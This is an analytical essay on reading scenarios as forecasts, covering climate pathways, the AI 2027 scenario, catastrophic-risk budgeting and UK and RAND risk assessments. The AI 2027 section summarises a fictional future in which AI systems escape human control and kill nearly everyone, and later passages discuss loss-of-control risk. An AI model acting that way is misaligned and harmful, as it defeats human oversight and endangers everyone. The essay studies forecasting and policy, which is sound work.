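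Schwalm and colleagues make a stronger case when they recommend RCP8.5 for studying physical risks over the next few decades, because a pathway can be useful for that even if it isn't the most likely one to 2100.

Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, worried about how people would use the correction. A *Wall Street Journal* opinion article that was highly dismissive of the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather, which argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, not the usually cited 3 to 5°C. Mann's complaint about the article doesn't show that RCP8.5 is likely, but he had reason to fear a second misreading, in which people treat an amount of warming as unlikely because an emissions pathway is unlikely.

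The two are different because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds. For carbon dioxide alone, the eventual warming ΔT is approximately:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here C/C₀ is the concentration relative to its starting level, and S is the warming caused by each doubling, which the IPCC long estimated at 1.5 to 4.5°C. If emissions double the concentration once and S is 4.5°C, the eventual warming is 4.5°C. If they double it twice and S is 1.5°C, the eventual warming is only 3°C. Ruling out the higher emissions would therefore not rule out the higher temperature.

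Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think the change very substantive. He is right that a new name does not change the physics, but it can matter a good deal to someone who reads only the name. Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis for a climate risk assessment*, had a deeper disagreement with Hausfather and Peters. They feared that a single set of best-estimate probabilities would give decision-makers false certainty and lead to costly adjustments if the world turned out differently. Grübler and Nakićenović had taken essentially the same position 19 years earlier.

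Researchers have since tried to estimate the missing probabilities. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the pathways with probabilistic simulations from four models and finds SSP5-8.5 unlikely for the second half of the century. Another calculation put the chance of passing 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 at 0.5%. These estimates depend on the models and on assumptions about rare events, but they are hard to reconcile with treating SSP5-8.5 as a default.

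The scenario set that Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed for the next round of climate models, known as CMIP7, has a lower emissions ceiling than SSP5-8.5. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 had become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. The new top pathway, called "High", represents the upper end of what they still consider plausible. That judgement is about probability and rests on evidence accumulated since the older pathways, but it doesn't give "High" a particular probability, and calling "High" business as usual would repeat the earlier mistake at a lower level of emissions.

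### A story with a year in its title

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit organisation, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. By March 2027 the company has a system that programs better than the best humans, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues and AI eventually kills nearly everybody. In the other, people slow down and keep control.

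Unlike the IPCC's scenarios, *AI 2027* was presented as a "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like, and separate quantitative forecasts were published as supporting research. Readers therefore had reason to treat it as a prediction, but some wrongly assumed that the year in the title was its authors' central estimate.

Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AGI was 2028 when the story came out, and his co-authors' medians were generally later. The authors afterwards added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat longer. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

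| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, the first year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. A person with this forecast would think it 70% likely that the event would not happen by the end of 2027. They could still reasonably set a story in 2027, since every other year is less likely.

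The whole story is much less likely to be right than its date alone, because all its other details would have to be right too. But detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are, as the forecasters in Istanbul showed.

### How people read *AI 2027*

On the day AI 2027 was published, the *New York Times* ran an article by Kevin Roose headlined "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". "Forecast" was a fair description given the authors' own words, but it didn't indicate which parts of the scenario had probabilities attached.

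Some critics went to the supporting research. In June 2025 titotal examined the model behind the timelines and objected in particular to its "superexponential" version. In this version, the length of task that an AI system can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, infinitely many doublings take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

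The task length therefore becomes infinite after about four years, almost regardless of where it starts, so the assumption about faster doublings matters far more than the data on present systems. This criticism concerns one method of estimating a date, and whether it is right does not settle whether the scenario will happen.

By November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported the group's revised timelines under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two years, but to a reader who remembered only the scenario's title, the estimate would have seemed to slip several years from 2027. The AI Futures Project responded to this and similar coverage with a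 post that set out its earlier and current forecasts and complained of substantial errors in the articles.

The authors are partly responsible for AI 2027 being read as a forecast. A title reaches more people than any other part of a publication, and theirs gave a year without a probability. The note about the modal year came months later.

### What the grades measure

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, for example, real AI systems would take 20 months to reach a level that those in the story reach in 13. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

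The pace measures how quickly events unfold relative to the scenario's timeline and is not a score out of 100. In the scenario, the programming system arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 23/0.65 months, or about 35, and arrive in early 2028. This calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant. Progress in the scenario accelerates because AI does more of the research, so the early grades could overestimate or underestimate the pace in later years.

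The 65% result also looks different beside the authors' medians. Suppose the story puts an event in mid-2027, 27 months after publication, and a forecaster's median for it is mid-2028, or 39 months after publication. That forecaster expected progress at about 27/39, or 69%, of the story's pace. The 65% result is close to that expectation, but clearly short of what someone who took the title as the central estimate would have expected.

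The grades provide less evidence about the story's most important claims. Its 2025 chapter describes better coding assistants, larger data centres and growing investment, which many people who did not believe in an AI takeover also expected. Most of the individual grades depend on the general speed of progress, like the forecasting tournament's questions on AI, so they are not independent tests.

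Grading the story also does not test the separate forecasts, which spread their probability over many years. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the literal timetable of *AI 2027* will be wrong, but a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of no AGI by then will not have been shown wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work, which included deciding what counted as a prediction. The exercise is still valuable, because they could not have graded a story without dates.

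### Recognising the mistake

People misread these scenarios in similar ways. One sign is the phrase "most scenarios show" used to support a conclusion about likelihood. Wigley and Raper counted emissions scenarios as if they were a random sample of possible futures. A reader of *AI 2027* could do the same by giving each of its two endings a probability of one half. *AI 2027* has a second ending because its authors also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so the number of endings reflects a literary choice, not a probability estimate.

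Words such as "default" and "business as usual" are another sign that a scenario is being read as a forecast, unless the writer explains what they mean. MIT FutureTech used "business as usual" as a condition, so its experts could estimate harm without saying how likely that condition was. Writers who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" often turned the condition of no climate policy into a claim about where emissions were going.

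A claim that a group "predicts AGI in 2027" should rest on the group's probability of AGI by the end of 2027, its median date, or at least a statement that 2027 is the most likely year. If the date comes only from a scenario, the group's median may be quite different, as Kokotajlo's was.

Checking a quotation against the original also helps. The IPCC printed its warning beside its scenarios, but a study that takes only the emissions figures omits it. Similarly, people who repeated only the title and the most frightening ending of *AI 2027* left out its supporting forecasts.

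Leaving out probabilities does not always prevent readers from treating scenarios as forecasts. The IPCC left them out, and some users assumed the pathways were equally likely while others treated the highest as the expected one. Schneider was right about this, and Webster and colleagues credit him with demonstrating the potential dangers. *AI 2027* had probabilities, but they were less prominent than the date. Authors can reduce both problems by stating next to a scenario whether they consider it typical, extreme or merely possible, and by giving a range of probabilities if they have one. If they don't, they can say that the number of scenarios does not indicate their likelihood and explain how they chose them.

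## What classes and probabilities each support in prevention planning

Prevention planners can use a list of scenarios without probabilities to look for weaknesses that several hazards share, notice hazards that nobody has a defence against, and design exercises. They need probabilities to choose between measures that compete for the same money, or to weigh the risks of a dangerous activity against its benefits.

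### Planning with classes alone

Avin and colleagues used their classes to find weaknesses that several disasters share. For example, an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war could each ruin the food supply by blocking sunlight. Someone planning for each disaster separately would probably think of asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament, but considering all three together might also lead them to producing food without sunlight, which would help whichever disaster happened. Avin and colleagues suggest that such food may deserve more attention than people first thought, though they don't rule out also spending on disarmament or deflection.

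Avin and colleagues also filled in their grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms a second time, with protective strategies in place of hazards. They entered the three strategies above, along with limits on human contact during a pandemic, tougher digital systems and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies. Planners can compare the two grids to look for cells with several hazards but no strategy. Other cells contain no known scenario, and Avin and colleagues recommend exploring these to look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

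But they warn that a measure that helps against several risks isn't automatically a priority. If the three sunlight-blocking disasters had a combined one-in-a-million chance of happening this century, and an equally deadly pandemic had a 1% chance, even a mediocre pandemic measure could save more lives than a perfect food programme.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the American government, uses a different grid to look for measures, with six hazards along one side and four points of intervention along the other. The study illustrates the four points with severe solar storms, which can wreck power networks. A community could avoid using electricity, switch equipment off when a storm approaches, keep spare transformers, or store food to last until engineers restore the power.

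Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent or interrupt a supervolcano eruption, so reducing that risk means limiting its effects. For AI, they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. When an assessment lists no measures, it can mean that none would work or that nobody has identified one that would. The AI case looks more like the second, since a government can prepare to restore the water supply without knowing whether an AI, a storm or a saboteur will cut it off.

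A classification also shows which experts to consult. Avin and colleagues propose a continually updated index of the disciplines relevant to each scenario, so that officials can assemble a team quickly. For a decade without sunlight, that team would need experts on crops and the atmosphere, as well as on why governments fail to cooperate.

Classes help organisers design exercises because each class specifies what has to go wrong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plans for a power cut on computers. An exercise in which the organisers switch off the computers would expose that mistake, however likely a power cut is. Classes also help organisers vary their exercises. A government that rehearses only epidemics, which grow in many small steps, will not find out whether it could cope with a disaster that is global from the first minute.

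Finally, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues match measures to the causes and mechanisms that define their classes:

| Class | Measures that suit it |
|---|---|
| Accident | Fail-safe designs, and insurance that makes operators pay for the damage they can expect to cause |
| Malicious | Work against extremism, and restricted access to dangerous information |
| Commons | Institutions that help countries cooperate |
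| Large | Preparations in advance, because the damage is global before anyone can react |
| Leverage | Safeguards at the few points where the damage multiplies |
| Cascading | Early detection, and plans that people can carry out at once |
| Vector | Isolated, self-sufficient refuges |

The table shows what kind of measure could work against each class, but not how much it would help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention Nick Beckstead's argument that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some of the same protection.

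### Choices that need probabilities

A government can divide its prevention budget better if it considers how likely each class is and how much each measure would reduce that likelihood. If it gave every class an equal share, its spending would depend on how somebody had drawn up the list. With four classes, pandemics would get 25% of the money. If an official split pandemics into natural, accidental and deliberate ones, there would be six classes and pandemics would get 50%, although the danger would be the same.

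Comparing a risk with a benefit also requires a probability. Willis and colleagues use the term "net risk" for the risk left after subtracting the benefits of its source and the effect of any protective measures. They apply it to AI, among other hazards, but find it less relevant to asteroids and supervolcanoes, which offer no inherent benefits.

Estimates of the expected deaths from bird flu research vary widely. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. With the same death tolls, Fouchier's probability estimate implies fewer than 0.05. Both sides describe a laboratory accident that leads to person-to-person spread, so the classification is the same. But the research would need enormous benefits to be worthwhile under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, and hardly any under Fouchier's.

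Setting an acceptable level of risk raises the same issue. If a regulator allowed one pandemic per million laboratory-years, Fouchier's laboratory would be well within the limit by his own estimate, while the average American laboratory would exceed it at least a hundredfold by Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The regulator would also need a single limit for all kinds of accident combined, because if each kind had its own limit, splitting one kind into two would double the risk allowed from those accidents.

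### One class or three?

Sometimes a choice between measures requires only a rough comparison of probabilities. Suppose a government can afford one of two measures, which cost the same. Measure A halves the probability of class 1. Measure B reduces the probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 by a fifth each. The three classes are mutually exclusive and their outcomes are equally bad, so the better measure is the one that lowers the total probability more:

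Reduction from A = p₁/2

Reduction from B = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/5

A is better if p₁/2 is greater than (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/5, which simplifies to:

p₁ > ⅔ (p₂ + p₃)

In other words, A is better if class 1 accounts for more than 40% of the combined probability of the three classes.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | A lowers the total by | B lowers the total by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 percentage points | 0.06 percentage points |
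| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.24 percentage points |

Measure B is better in the first row and measure A is better in the second. Choosing the measure that covers more classes would mean choosing B both times, which in the second row would give up more than half of the possible reduction.

The government can choose the better measure without exact probabilities. If all three probabilities were a thousand times lower, each measure would do a thousandth as much good, but the same one would still be better. If an expert can say only that class 1 is at least as likely as the other two combined, that is enough to choose A. But the size of the probabilities matters for deciding whether either measure is worth its cost.

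Mistakes close to the threshold also have small consequences. If class 1 accounts for 42% of the combined probability, A would remove 21% of the total and B would remove 20%. A planner who slightly underestimated class 1 and chose B would remove only one percentage point less than with A.

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) uses a similar idea to decide when research into global catastrophic risks (GCRs) is worth its cost. Barrett calculates the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better a decision would turn out on average if the uncertainty were resolved before it was made. His example uses two types of near-Earth object, but the method also works for measures A and B.

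A planner who thinks the two rows of the table equally likely would choose A, which lowers the total by 0.275 percentage points on average, over B, which lowers it by 0.15. A planner who knew which row was true would choose B in the first case and A in the second, for an average reduction of 0.28 percentage points. Perfect information would therefore add only 0.005 percentage points to the reduction. If A costs £275 million, each thousandth of a percentage point costs £1 million, and at that price research to find out which row is true would be worth at most £5 million for this decision. It could be worth more if other decisions also depended on it.

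### Spreading effort over the defence layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend dividing a large budget between prevention, response and resilience. Because a risk must get past all three layers to cause extinction, its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 20%, 10% and 1%, the probability of extinction from this risk, p, is 0.02%. Halving any one of them halves p to 0.01%.

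Planners should therefore compare relative reductions. Lowering e from 1% to 0.5% brings p down to 0.01%, while lowering c from 20% to 12% brings it down only to 0.012%, even though the cut to c is larger in percentage points. A planner who can estimate the proportion by which a given sum would reduce each factor therefore does not need to know c, g or e themselves. That proportion may still be hard to estimate, especially for e, because nobody has seen a global catastrophe end in extinction.

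Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' case for spreading money across the layers relies on diminishing returns, not just on the fact that the layers' probabilities multiply. If halving any layer's probability always cost £1 million, £7 million would buy seven halvings and reduce p to 1/128 of its value, whether the government spent it all on prevention or divided it up. But suppose the first halving in each layer costs £1 million, the second £2 million and the third £4 million. Spending £7 million on prevention alone then buys three halvings and reduces p to an eighth of its value. Dividing the same sum among the layers buys a first halving in all three and a second in two, which reduces p to 1/32.

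A government with £1 million could buy only one halving, so it should concentrate on one layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues limit their advice to relatively large budgets and make an exception for a layer that is very hard to improve. Once a large asteroid has hit Earth, g is close to 1 and little can be done to lower it, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

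The argument also assumes that strengthening one layer leaves the others unchanged. If half of all laboratory outbreaks would die out on their own and 20% of the rest would become global, g is 10% overall. A safety rule that prevented only the outbreaks that would have died out anyway would halve c, but g would double to 20% and p would stay the same.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't analysed such interactions. They give an example in which travel restrictions slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment, so a stronger response weakens resilience. A single problem can also disable a defence that would normally work. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so much traffic to theirs that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

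Removing a problem that can weaken every layer can help all of them. Regional wars, for example, can make governments less willing to cooperate on prevention, response and resilience. A measure that cut c, g and e by a fifth each would lower p by almost half, since 0.8³ is 0.51. Measure B achieved much less with the same cut of a fifth because it applied to three alternative classes, whose probabilities are added, rather than to successive stages, whose probabilities are multiplied.

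All of this applies to a single risk, or to several that the planner treats as a group. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they don't address how to divide resources between different risks. Halving a 1% risk does a thousand times as much good as halving a 0.001% risk, and the planner needs estimates of p to tell which risk is larger.

### Break-even probabilities and ranges

A planner who cannot estimate a probability can ask how high it would have to be to justify a measure. If a measure costs K and reduces the probability of a loss L by a fraction r, its expected benefit is r × p × L. The benefit equals the cost at the break-even probability:

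p* = K / (r × L)

Suppose a five-year programme costs £100 million and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. Then p* is £100 million divided by £500 billion, or 0.02%. Estimates of 0.3% and 3% are both well above p*, so the planner doesn't have to choose between them and can concentrate on whether the true probability might be below 0.02%.

Ranges work well with this method because a range settles the decision if all of it lies on one side of the break-even point. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree to estimate the annual chance of inadvertent nuclear war at 0.02% to 7%. Even the lowest figure comes to about 0.1% over five years. If the £100 million programme halved that risk, it would be worthwhile anywhere in the range.

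If a range of probability estimates includes the break-even point, planners can't use it to tell whether a preventive measure is worthwhile. Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war in the 21st century that varied from negligible to more than 80%, a range that includes almost any break-even point. The ends of a range are also estimates, so the true probability may lie outside it if an analyst has left out an important cause or wrongly treated two safeguards as independent.

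Break-even analysis also needs values for r and L, which can be as uncertain as the probability. The loss is especially troublesome for extinction. Willis and colleagues cite a calculation that, under certain assumptions, perhaps 80 trillion more people could live in the future. Valuing all of them at £1 million each would lower the break-even probability for the £100 million programme from 0.02% to about 1 in 400 billion. Almost any measure with some effect would pass this test, and no available evidence could show that a risk was below the threshold. A measure that passes may still not be the best use of the money, because dozens of others may pass too.

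### Plans that work under many assumptions

Robust decision-making starts with a plan instead of a probability. Analysts test the plan against many sets of assumptions, find where it does badly, change it and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably under most or all of those sets, even if another plan would do better under some.

The table applies this to measures A and B and to a third option, which spends half the money on each. It assumes that half the money buys half the effect:

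| Assumed p₁, p₂, p₃ | A alone | B alone | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.05 points | 0.06 points | 0.055 points |
| 1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.5 points | 0.24 points | 0.37 points |
| 0.1%, 1%, 1% | 0.05 points | 0.42 points | 0.235 points |
| Largest shortfall from the best option | 0.37 points | 0.26 points | 0.185 points |

Splitting the money is never the best choice, but its largest shortfall is smaller than the other two options' largest shortfalls. A planner who most wanted to avoid a big mistake would choose it, without needing to judge which row is most likely.

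The result depends on which rows are in the table. Without the last row, A would have the smallest maximum shortfall, at 0.01 points. Adding a row in which class 2 has a probability of 50% would strongly favour B. An analyst who leaves out that row because it is far-fetched has made a judgement about its probability and should say so. Someone also has to decide what counts as an acceptable result.

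A measure that covers many hazards is not necessarily robust in this sense. Food production without sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, an eruption or a nuclear war, but it would be a poor investment if all three were extremely unlikely. To test whether it is robust, an analyst would have to try different estimates of its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster.

Plans can also change as evidence arrives, so that less depends on the first guess. A government might fund a small factory now for food made without sunlight, and decide in advance to expand it if a large volcano showed signs of erupting. Willis and colleagues favour such adaptive planning, together with repeated stress tests of existing and proposed measures. Both work best for dangers that give some warning and can be hard to apply to sudden ones.

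### The UK National Risk Register

British officials plan for many dangers at once by giving each one a fixed scenario and a broad likelihood band. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of an internal assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each entry describes a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

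In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, officials first draft a scenario, then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The scenario gives hospitals and other organisations something definite to prepare for, and is "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The worst case for a pandemic has up to half the population falling ill, so an employer can check whether it could keep working with that many people sick.

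The likelihood bands are estimates:

| Score | Chance that the scenario occurs within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Two risks with the same score can therefore have different annual probabilities. If the chance is the same every year, the 5% to 25% band corresponds to about 1% to 5.6% a year for a pandemic, but 2.5% to 13.4% a year for a cyber attack.

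Despite their width, the bands can settle some choices. If class 1 in the earlier example scored 4 and the other two classes each scored 2, p₁ would be at least 5% and p₂ + p₃ at most 2%, so measure A would be better. If class 1 scored 3 instead, p₁ could be as low as 1%, and measure B might be better.

The bands are much less useful for existential risks, most of which would score 1. A disaster with a 0.19% chance in five years gets the same score as one with a 0.00001% chance, although the first is 19,000 times as likely. The bottom band also includes probabilities above and below the 0.02% break-even point, so a planner could not use a score of 1 to judge whether the £100 million programme was worthwhile.

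Estimates also influence which scenarios are included. Officials who exclude highly unlikely extremes must first judge what is highly unlikely, as Bostrom did when he left supervolcanoes off his list. Excluding extremes makes sense for planning hospital capacity. But a pandemic that killed everyone would be an extreme version of the pandemic entry, so its probability can't be inferred from the 5% to 25% band for a pandemic. Someone interested in extinction would have to write a separate scenario and estimate its probability.

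The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how officials compiled an earlier edition of the assessment. They aimed to select a representative set of risks, rather than every risk, to support planning for common consequences, whatever their cause. The UK government maintains national stockpiles and expert response teams for this purpose. Officials can identify common consequences from the scenarios alone, but to decide how much to stockpile, they must also judge how likely and how severe a shortage might be.

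Adding up the 95 likelihoods would also be a mistake, because several entries could describe parts of the same disaster. For example, a national power cut can stop the water supply and communications.

Officials also classify risks as acute or chronic, and assess each class by a separate method. Acute risks, which the register scores, are distinct events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks wear a country down over many years, and the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) identifies 26 of them. In February 2026 Jarvis, the responsible minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI's challenges as a chronic risk (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That class doesn't fit every case. A sudden loss of control would be no less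 likely because AI is classed as a chronic risk, and it would be a distinct event that could require a response within hours.

### RAND's assessment for the American government

In a 2022 law, Congress ordered an assessment of six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, Willis and colleagues describe how it could lead to disaster and what is known about its likelihood, consequences and possible countermeasures. They consider deaths, damage to ecosystems and society, and the loss of human capabilities, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt.

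They give probabilities only where they think the evidence allows it:

| Hazard | What Willis and colleagues report about likelihood |
|---|---|
| Large asteroid, about 3 km across | One impact every 10 million years or so |
| Super-eruption | 0.0067% a year, or about one in 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% |
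| Pandemic | No overall figure, but strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase |
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain |

The first two figures are frequencies of events, not probabilities of human extinction. The eruption rate is equivalent to about a 0.03% chance in five years, well within the lowest British band.

Willis and colleagues didn't produce a comparable number for every hazard because AI is new, eruptions of this size are rare and long past, and scientists poorly understand some of the processes behind extreme climate change. Structured surveys of experts would probably not help much with the newest risks. They also argue that one scale for such different hazards "would submerge more information than it would reveal". A reader who saw only the numbers for asteroids and AI would not know that the first was based on craters and telescope observations and the second mostly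 on opinion.

Weak evidence is a good reason to report the quality of the evidence beside each estimate, as Willis and colleagues do, but a weaker reason to leave an estimate out. Their table has no probability for AI, yet a government that must decide how much to spend on AI safety will still act as if it had an estimate. Willis and colleagues anticipate that people may mistake low confidence for low probability.

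Their overall conclusion also includes an estimate that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably increase further over the next decade, although they can't quantify the increase for AI. Their list of hazards could not have shown this, since it would be the same if the risk were falling.

The two governments' documents combine classification and estimation in different ways:

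| | UK register | RAND assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Acute or chronic, malicious or not, and a worst-case scenario for each acute risk | Six hazards, pathways for each, four kinds of consequence and four points of intervention |
| Estimate | A likelihood band and an impact score for each acute scenario | Frequencies, ranges or a verbal judgement, and the expected direction of change |
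| Where the two mix | Officials exclude scenarios they consider highly unlikely | The list came from Congress, and AI can make nuclear war or pandemics more likely, so its entries overlap |

The British format helps planners compare and prioritize 95 emergencies, but it provides little information about the rarest and worst ones. The RAND format can include extinction and lets analysts admit ignorance, but a planner who wants to divide prevention money between AI and nuclear war has to supply the missing probabilities or use a method that doesn't need them.

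Willis and colleagues recommend writing plans for hazards whose assessments have adequate evidence, and funding research on the others. A government that did only this might write detailed plans for asteroids but only fund research on AI, even if AI were far more dangerous. Willis and colleagues compare this mistake to searching only under the lamppost, where the light is good. They therefore also recommend adapting plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which for AI could mean acting before anyone has a well-supported probability.

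## Whether weakly supported numbers should guide policy

Willis and colleagues gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, although the government they were advising must still decide how much to spend on preventing one. Other researchers are divided over whether a poorly supported estimate is better or worse than none. They disagree about how informative such estimates are and what officials do with them once they are published.

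### Choosing between risks

Kaplan and Garrick observe that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. On their view, no risk is acceptable or unacceptable by itself. A government might reasonably accept a large risk that brings a large benefit and reject a much smaller risk that it could remove cheaply. It should also ask what else the money could buy, such as safer cars or cleaner drinking water. These comparisons require probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick call probability "the science of handling the lack of data", so they see a lack of data as a reason to use probability.

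Beard and colleagues likewise hold that setting priorities and trading one risk against another require numbers. Suppose a new AI tool for designing drugs would save 10,000 lives a year but could also help someone make a virus that kills 10 million people. If only the number of lives matters, a government should allow the tool only if it raises the annual chance of such an attack by less than 0.1 percentage points. An official who approves the tool without mentioning probability has acted as if the increase were smaller than that. Officials who refuse to state a number therefore still rely on one, and nobody can challenge it because it is unstated.

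But a decision doesn't always reveal what the official believes. The official may have no legal power to ban the tool, or may think that people who want a ban must prove their case first. Kaplan and Garrick wanted decision-makers to see a whole family of curves, and warned that reducing the curves to one number loses a great deal of information. Their argument supports giving officials a probability along with its uncertainty much more than it supports circulating a bare "10%".

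### No reference class and no theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as advice to private companies, but they argue that governments must justify their use of power to the public. For example, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes an explanation to the people who would have benefited from those models.

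An estimate can be justified by past cases, a theory or the forecaster's record, and some critics think all three fail for existential risk. Insurers use past cases, estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that even apparently unique events belong to reference classes. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

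Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these cases don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The choice of class can also change the answer by far more than 20%. Mammal species die out at a rate of up to about 0.018% per century, but every human species except *Homo sapiens* is already extinct. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class and that AI differs only in degree. To that extent, their objection supports giving very wide ranges at least as well as giving no estimate.

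A good theory can support a probability estimate when past cases are missing. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of busts for a hidden jewel. Physics allows similar estimates for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones and estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, several researchers have assumed that a system as capable as a person would need roughly as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far less well founded than the physics of asteroids. Even if it were right, it would only help estimate when such a system will arrive, not how likely people are to lose control of it.

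Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters' ran from practically zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

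These figures contain some information, although their wide spread shows that they are not measurements. For example, three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, so a minister who hears that forecasters agree on 10% has been misinformed.

### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past success also fails to justify trusting forecasters who can't explain an estimate, because a good record on elections is little evidence of accuracy about extinction. They add that overestimating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score, and support this with a thought experiment.

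Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make around a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, each would need around a hundred million. They conclude that such overestimation is "empirically undetectable".

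That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck swamps the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out:

| Test | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| The same questions | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
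| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

In the last row, the true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five of the 1,000 events happen, while the cautious forecaster's 1% implies ten. Overestimation can therefore be detected when there are a thousand rare events to forecast. There is no such set of events for human extinction, and a forecaster who is good at predicting rare house fires may not be good at predicting extinction. The objection about reference classes is therefore the main one here, and the arithmetic of scoring adds little to it.

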